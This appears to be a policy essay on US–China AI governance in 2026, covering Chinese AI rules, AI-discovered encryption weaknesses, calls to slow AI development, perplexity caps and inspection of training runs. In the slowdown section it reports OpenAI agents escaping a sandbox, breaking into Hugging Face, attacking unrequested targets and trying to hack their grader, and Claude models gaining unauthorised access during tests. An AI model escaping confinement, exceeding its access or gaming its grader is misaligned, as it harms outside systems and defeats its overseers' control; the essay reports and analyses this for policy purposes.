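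ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a common standard that both the United States and China accept. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI by naming the people responsible, assessing the risks and effects of each system, keeping records, and correcting what goes wrong. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025, and China adopted the text as a national standard. The standard is modest, because an auditor checks whether a company has a procedure for dealing with risk, and a company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model.

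The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose full members are governments, though companies can propose draft standards. Chinese companies have been very active there, including on facial recognition. Critics objected that the facial recognition drafts described surveillance features but barely covered privacy. Poorer countries often adopt ITU standards as policy.

The sharpest dispute was over "New IP", a proposed replacement for the basic rules computers use to exchange data on the internet. Huawei and its Chinese partners presented it at the ITU in 2019, arguing that the existing rules couldn't support uses such as holograms and remote surgery. American and European opponents replied that other bodies already maintained those rules, and feared the new design would help governments cut off individual users. The ITU's study groups did not take it up, and parts of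 it later returned under other names.

These two cases differ mostly in subject. Both governments can accept a rule on keeping records, but the design of the network itself affects how much control a state has over its citizens, and engineering can't settle that question. A standard for dangerous capabilities would fall in between. Engineers could agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but governments would have to decide what result should stop its release, and the committees have no mandate to make that decision.

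### Chinese rules and Chinese practice

A common objection to any agreement is that China wouldn't keep it. China's record at home provides only indirect evidence about this, since no binding AI agreement exists for it to break.

China regulates AI services more heavily than the United States does. It has had a security review for public AI services since August 2023, and by March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 services. Under the technical requirements, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The risks to test for include incitement against the state, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

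The government enforces these rules. The Cyberspace Administration said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign. But the requirements mostly cover the output that models give the Chinese public. They don't apply to a company that only publishes a model for download or serves foreigners. This may be why DeepSeek's R1-0528 did so badly in CAISI's safety tests even though China regulates AI strictly.

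China relies on guidance for the more extreme dangers. According to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2026, explicitly added the danger of losing human control. The first version, from 2024, already mentioned AI that copies itself and seeks power. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

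Companies' safety reporting was poor until recently. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Developers published safety reports for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Many of the others may have been small models that nobody would expect to be dangerous, and without the same count for American companies, we can't say which country's companies are worse.

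In the autumn of 2026 several large companies did much more:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside tests of extreme risks, the first major Chinese company to do so.
- DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 and published its parameters in stages.
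- Alibaba added safeguards to its new model and kept the stronger version closed.

Thorbecke also describes a Shanghai laboratory that tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities a system would need to escape control. These steps are voluntary and only a few weeks or months old. Companies could drop them as quickly as they adopted them, particularly if safety measures started to drive customers away.

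Thorbecke's best argument is that a ruling party obsessed with control has little reason to tolerate machines that nobody controls. The Chinese government could also make its companies obey a common rule if it wanted to, probably more easily than Washington could. The remaining worry is that the government might stop wanting to, and that foreigners wouldn't notice.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a useful comparison. It ended permitted production of the gas CFC-11 by 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions had been rising for several years. Measurements taken in South Korea and Japan, which required no permission to enter China, traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where factories were illegally using the gas to make foam. China tightened its inspections, and emissions fell again.

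Outsiders can download an open-weight model and test it, as CAISI has done with several Chinese ones. This makes Chinese compliance with a standard for finished models unusually easy to check, although air sampling can't detect training runs as it can nuclear tests. Chinese testers would find it harder to test the best American models, because their developers keep the parameters secret.

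## AI-found weaknesses in encryption and software

The United States and China already share technical standards for encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Designers publish the algorithms and users keep only the keys secret, so a browser in Shanghai can connect securely to a bank in New York. Encryption protects bank logins, private calls and electricity grids, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Banks, hospitals and governments in both countries use many of the same algorithms, so a weakness in a shared algorithm exposes both countries.

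### Why encryption can fail

Most secure connections begin with public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message but only the recipient can unlock it. RSA, one of the two main systems, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors.

In a tiny example, the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Someone who knows the two primes can work out a private number, 7, that reverses this, because 31⁷ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 4. Anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11, but in the widely used version RSA-2048 the product has 617 digits.

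Nobody has proved that the math problems behind encryption are hard to solve. People trust them because mathematicians have tried for decades to find a shortcut and failed. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI might find one.

The other main system, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different mathematical problem. Segal writes in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* that a large quantum computer could break both, perhaps within five to ten years. Cryptographers have therefore designed "post-quantum" algorithms based on other mathematics, and the American standards agency NIST published its first standards for them in 2024.

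### The events of late 2026

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that an AI model had helped researchers weaken a proposed post-quantum signature scheme and improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither result affected a system in use, and the company published both. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was the best possible time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because engineers were still choosing the new algorithms.

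The companies kept later findings secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

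In mid-November Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break encryption, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this account to The Information. Around the same time, according to the New York Times, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

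On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal offices publicly warned that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Eight large technology companies endorsed the guidance that day.

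These messages sound contradictory, but an adversary can record encrypted data now and decrypt them years later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that an organisation is in trouble if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to change the encryption > years until someone can break it

A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs five years to switch to new encryption is already late if its current encryption will be broken in 24 years.

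The agencies didn't name the weak algorithms, so outsiders had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected their clues. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the problem might lie in common 256-bit elliptic curves, and the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken". Cryptographers call an algorithm broken if any attack on it takes less work than expected, even if the attack is still too slow to use. The Financial Times's sources said RSA-2048 was not compromised. Elliptic curves are therefore the most likely candidate, but all of this is inference or hearsay. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption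 warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said they saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

In a joint statement on 5 December, which Anthropic (2026) published, the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and they agreed with the view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

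It is unclear how much research stopped. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but didn't know whether every company had complied. The NSA disputed such reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since an agency could ask companies to pause one kind of research without regarding that as slowing AI. Chen's instruction suggests that OpenAI, at least, had stopped some of the work.

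VandeHei adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the research, and that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If so, the government has secretly practised some regulation while publicly opposing "robust regulation", and fear of China was one reason for its caution. The game-theory model, in which a close rival only ever pushes a developer to take more risk, leaves out the possibility that the rival might steal the dangerous result.

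### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that governments should not slow this research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that people who make a dangerous discovery should handle it carefully and give engineers time to respond. But she argues that cryptographers trust an algorithm because many people have openly tried to break it and failed, so less research would leave the world with algorithms that nobody had properly tested. Also, nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

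Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Her argument is strong against a long halt but weaker against a short one. If American companies are some months ahead, a pause might delay the first practical attack while banks replace their encryption. It would also delay the discovery of flaws in the replacements, so the case for a pause depends on whether they have already been tested enough.

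### Whom to tell about a flaw

Telling everyone about a flaw lets engineers in every country start repairs, but it also helps attackers until the repairs are finished. Telling only one government limits how many people know about the flaw, but it gives that government an advantage, because it can protect its own systems first or use the flaw to spy. If a rival finds the same flaw, everyone who wasn't told is exposed.

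Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually tell the maker privately and set a deadline for fixing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, gives makers 90 days and usually waits 30 days after a timely fix before publishing details. This practice works across borders; Chinese researchers, for example, have reported many flaws to Microsoft and Apple.

Both governments also want to hear about flaws early. The United States has an official process for deciding whether to reveal flaws its agencies find. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Since September 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Later that year an engineer at Alibaba found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used program, and reported it to the American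 foundation that maintains the program. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly.

The 90-day practice suits encryption poorly because no single maker can fix an algorithm and thousands of products have to change. The closest precedent is probably SHA-1, an algorithm designed by the NSA that computers used to check whether anyone had altered a file. In 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun and two colleagues announced a way to defeat it in about 2⁶⁹ steps instead of the expected 2⁸⁰, which was about 2,000 times faster but still impractical. Because the method was published openly, both countries had 12 years to prepare before researchers first defeated SHA-1 in practice in 2017, around the time the main web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates.

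Attempts to keep software weaknesses secret have a poor record. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using versions of NSA tools in 2016, about a year before unknown people leaked those tools online. Criminals and other states then used the leaked tools, and one of the attacks disrupted British hospitals.

The weaknesses found in 2026 may not stay secret for long either. Two companies found weaknesses independently, within months of each other, which suggests that others can too. The best Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind. If the American findings date from the summer, Chinese companies might have comparable models by the spring of 2027. The lag could be longer because the American models were unreleased, but theft could shorten it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace their own encryption by the end of June 2027, and most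 organisations will take much longer.

The warning also helps a rival. Beijing Daily's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) relayed it to Chinese readers the next day, so Chinese mathematicians know there are weaknesses to find. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA told operators in its guidance to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used ones. Guidance specific enough to help defenders also shows others where to look for those weaknesses.

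But vague advice also does harm. Bitcoin fell to a two-year low after the warnings, and Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the change and cause outages. The government did brief selected outsiders, including Cloudflare. According to a report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), British officials also confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed. This roughly fits Mügge's expectation that governments worried about security cooperate mainly with existing allies.

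### China's separate standards

China also has its own encryption algorithms, which its rules favour for sensitive systems. The main public-key algorithm, SM2, uses 256-bit elliptic curves, so if Valsorda's guess is right, it might share a weakness with its American counterparts. In November a Chinese standards committee published draft encryption requirements for critical infrastructure, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

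China is choosing its own post-quantum algorithms instead of adopting NIST's. In September it published 119 proposals and let researchers anywhere test them. In *NGCC Round 1*, Ivezic (2026) counted 104 public findings in the first three days, many from AI-assisted checks of the code. Researchers broke five designs outright on the second day.

By the end of November, researchers at a Finnish and a Chinese university had compiled 556 findings. They credited Chinese AI models with helping on 63 of them and rated 25 of those critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). New proposals are much easier targets than algorithms that have survived decades of attack, so these results don't show that Chinese models could repeat the secret American findings.

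Rivalry may therefore split a standard that the two countries now largely share, although the testing remains open to foreigners. If they used separate algorithms, a single flaw would be less likely to expose everyone. But each government would have less reason to report a flaw in the other's algorithm, since its own systems would not be affected.

### AI-assisted attacks

Intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that dangerous AI-assisted attacks were months, not years, away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a similar warning from more than 100 companies in August. Days later, OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and said it would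 at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

In October the NSA and other agencies warned about hackers linked to the Chinese government who combined automated and manual methods to steal sensitive data, though automated methods don't necessarily involve AI.

Open-weight models are useful to attackers because nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded one, and users can remove its safeguards. A limit like OpenAI's therefore protects hospitals and water plants only until an open-weight model is equally good at hacking. A common standard on hacking ability would have to cover open-weight models as well as those that companies keep on their own servers.

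### Each side's fear of the other's models

Beijing at first suspected that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos was hype, or an excuse to deny China access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that this had turned into concern by May 2026. Chinese officials worried that American companies would build powerful hacking models and refuse to let China use them for defence, leaving Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this worry gives China an incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* described the same shift in September.

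Western governments have the opposite fear, of models that anyone can obtain. The US Treasury has alleged that attackers use Chinese models. This is plausible, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but an attacker who downloads one may have no connection to the Chinese government. British officials went further and said China itself was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. China's foreign ministry rejected this as a smear and called for new rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026).

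In the same DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo proposed that the US government consider including China in defensive uses of such models. Chinese users already get some protection when an American company uses a restricted model to repair Windows or an open-source program, because they receive the update too, but software used mainly in China benefits less.

American companies could report flaws in Chinese software to its makers without giving anyone the AI model that found them. Reports of the most serious flaws could go through the incident channel, the direct line for AI warnings that the two governments agreed to set up in September. The obstacle is China's 48-hour rule, which would require the maker to pass each report to the ministry. American officials might fear that Chinese intelligence would use the flaw before anyone repaired it.

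## The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development

By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that warned the NSA about encryption, were among those asking for slower AI development. The most common reply was that China wouldn't slow down too. Earlier appeals had met the same reply since 2023, but most came from people who didn't run AI companies.

### The appeals of 2023 and 2025

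In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but no major laboratory stopped.

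Two months later the Center for AI Safety, also American, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The statement included no specific measures, which probably made it easier for competitors to sign.

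The October 2025 statement was much more demanding. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Zhang, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. The heads of the leading American laboratories did not sign. The Chinese signatures show that some of China's most senior computer scientists share the concern, but they cannot commit their government to a ban.

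In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. He compares studying the dangers of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### What changed in the summer of 2026

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask for the slowdown itself yet. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

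Amodei went further in September and gave two reasons. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment the company had set up for them and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

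The incident is good evidence that a leading company could lose control of its agents. The forecast is much less certain, because the incident did minimal damage and the forecast assumes that abilities will grow faster than defences. The problem was not limited to OpenAI. As Chen noted in Global Times, Anthropic disclosed on 9 September four cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests.

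OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer. The company called for mandatory federal safety rules for the few laboratories at the frontier, and for compatible international standards on when development should slow or stop, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). By 12 September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to slow down, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026).

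Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, much as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what other companies did. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need the government's help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Models would keep improving under the plan, but more slowly.

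### The answer from Washington

Asked on Sunday 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down or face tighter rules, President Trump said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. He called the critics "very negative forces" and said the scenarios they described would not happen.

Like Trump, Amodei wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and he would limit any slowdown by democracies to preserve that lead. China's foreign ministry criticised this as fear-mongering. Amodei and Trump mainly disagree about how dangerous the technology is and whether it is worth giving up some of the lead for safety.

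On 29 September the White House published its accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's safety commitments as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Around the same time, a public campaign called Team Human began demanding an international agreement to slow down.

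On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). An order in their favour would bind only the companies they sued, not Chinese ones. The case may also discourage executives from giving such warnings publicly.

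### A limit measured by perplexity

Slowing AI development requires some way to measure its speed. Pachocki (2026) proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, soon after AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that the proof and a study of AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many people in the industry.

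Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short line probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.8, so its average uncertainty is that of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own unpublished code, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. The drop looks small because most tokens in a program are easy to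 guess, and the improvement comes from the few that are hard.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the measure into a proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

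Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he objected to basing a limit on loss, because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face incident suggests one danger, which is that agents trained to pursue a score may learn to attack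 the system that produces it.

OpenAI's record supports the objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A cap at about GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in between, including its first reasoning models. Pretraining has become more important again since GPT-5.3, so a cap might work better now than it would have in 2024.

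Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much difference a cap would make. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a year's progress would take a little less than two years under a cap. Ivanov warns that it might not, and companies that couldn't improve pretraining would presumably work harder on everything else. But Amodei hopes to gain only a year or two, so a cap could be worth having even if it only partly slowed progress.

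Comparing companies is harder. Kaplan's scores come from Anthropic's code and Pachocki's from OpenAI's. The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software cuts the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 800, their losses per token are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. To solve the difference in code, an outside evaluator could test every model on the same text, kept secret so that no company could train on it.

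### Competitor clauses in company safety policies

The leading companies' safety policies already allow for a rival that doesn't cooperate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

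Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in a footnote. If a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent measures, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because Anthropic would be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

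None of these clauses mentions China, so a careless American company could also trigger them. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than its rival offers less protection than it seems to, because if every company promises only to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, every company's standard depends on that company's.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any such adjustment. It says it did the opposite in September, when it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped a training sandbox. Anthropic did weaken its policy with competitors in mind. In February 2026 it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Kaplan told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy,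 Anthropic would delay development if it thought it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Seven months later Amodei asked everyone to slow down. The two decisions are more consistent than they look, because both rest on the belief that a single company can do little by stopping alone. They also show that a company's private promise is much weaker than a rule that binds its competitors.

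### Stay ahead and use the lead

In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI so that they, rather than authoritarian governments, shape the rules for it. Democracies already have far more computing power and mainly need to avoid giving it away. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to chips was the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap. A lead also matters for safety because, as in the game-theory model, a developer that is well ahead can stop to repair a dangerous model without losing its place.

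The weakness is that the United States leads by only four to nine months, so it can't get the year or two that Amodei wants by slowing alone. If it is seven months ahead and halves its speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 14 months. The United States will have made seven months' worth of progress in that time, so it will have delayed its own AI by seven months. Slowing more or less sharply changes how soon China catches up, but the total delay by then always equals the lead.

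The United States could gain more from slowing down if Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. Tighter chip controls might also help. But in either case the United States would eventually have to use its lead to slow down, and Trump has said only that he wants to keep the lead.

### Stop using the race as an excuse

Critics argue that the people who cite China as a reason not to slow down are the ones who profit from speed. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Amodei uses fear of the Chinese Communist Party to justify building a technology that he himself describes as catastrophically dangerous. Thorbecke calls the appeal to China "America's favorite 'but-China' argument" and thinks recent safety work in China has weakened it. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, has said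 that self-improving AI will require international cooperation, so American companies can no longer assume that nobody in China would want to talk.

One test of the charge is whether those who cite China act as though they believe their own argument. The Trump administration does so only partly. In December 2025 it cleared the H200 chip for sale to China, which by its own reasoning should shorten the lead it wants to protect. Audits and incident reports would also slow American companies very little, so the race is a weak reason not to require them by law. Amodei is more consistent, since Anthropic accepted evaluators without waiting for anyone else and favours chip controls, although those controls also hurt its competitors.

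The argument that China wouldn't slow AI development if the United States did could be correct even if people make it insincerely. China has promised "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, and a few encouraging months at its companies don't show that the Chinese government would match a US slowdown.

### Make the race safer without slowing it

In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du accept that neither government will slow down, because each fears that the other would gain. They argue that the United States doesn't need to trust China, share its models or slow its own work to benefit from cooperation on safety. Both countries want to contain an AI-driven cyber incident before it spreads through shared software, supply chains and third countries. An agreement on that wouldn't weaken either country's position relative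 to the other, so it should be the easiest to reach.

This is probably the most practical proposal, and it is well suited to accidents that leave time for a warning. It does much less about the danger that most worries Amodei and Pachocki, that capabilities will grow faster than anyone can learn to control them, because a warning system doesn't teach anyone how to control them. In September, Lehane conceded for OpenAI that if a company can't meet certain safety standards without slowing down, safety should come first.

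### Slow down only with verification

Washington can't learn what a secret laboratory in China is doing from Zhang Ya-Qin's and Andrew Yao's signatures, and Amodei's promises can't reassure Beijing either. A state that slows down on trust alone may let a rival that cheats take the lead. With inspections, each side can make its restraint depend on what it sees the other doing, which would resolve the trust dilemma described earlier.

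The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that Amodei relies too much on the democratic coalition and that, if the risks are as large as he says, governance can't stop at the coalition's borders. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big jump in capability, and to draw on arms-control methods that work between states that have little trust in each other.

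This position risks delay. Washington and Moscow took years to agree on how to count missiles, and Amodei thinks the serious risk may begin within 12 months. A government that doesn't want a slowdown can also keep declaring the inspections inadequate. The condition is therefore more convincing when it comes from people who are funding inspection methods now, and the July statement was right to call for the tools first.

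### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are hard to hide. An H200 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, would therefore need about 32,500 chips running for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. Satellites can find data centers that large, and power companies know who uses the electricity.

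| | What inspectors could use | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, location checks | Smuggled chips, old stock, undeclared Chinese chips |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small scattered sites; what the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Saved copies of the model, repeated samples of the work | Runs on chips nobody declared |
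| Use inside a company | Embedded evaluators | Almost everything, if they are outside |
| Better methods | Interviews, publications | Ideas that achieve the same with less computing |

A location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted server within one millisecond, it can't be more than 150 kilometres away. The check requires chips with secure keys, and it can show where a chip is but not what it is computing.

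In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a model was trained. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model during training, and the developer would keep a log of the data and settings. Inspectors could then repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result. A few stretches would be enough, because the developer couldn't predict which ones inspectors would choose and would risk discovery by falsifying any of them. But inspectors would see valuable secrets, so both governments would want the checks to run on sealed equipment that neither controlled alone.

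Reinforcement learning is harder to monitor. Much of it consists of a model producing answers for a grader to score, and developers can spread that work over many sites, as they can when they serve customers. Automated AI research is harder still, because from outside, thousands of agents running experiments look much like thousands of agents doing accounting. The activity that prompted the calls for a slowdown is among the hardest to verify from a distance, so inspectors would have to be inside the company. Anthropic has accepted this, but Beijing would have to let foreign inspectors into companies it considers strategic, and Washington would face the same demand.

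A perplexity check, like other tests of finished models, would be somewhat easier in China than in the United States, because anyone can score a base model whose parameters are public, as Ivanov did. But outsiders can run the check only after release, when a company may have been using the model internally for months. The check would also stop working if Chinese companies followed Alibaba in keeping their strongest models closed.

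## US–China talks on AI and human control of weapons

The US and China began official talks on AI in 2024. The two sides have exchanged views on risks, discussed how to warn each other of accidents, and said that people should stay in charge of weapons. Neither government has publicly proposed the more ambitious step of letting inspectors into the other's AI companies.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

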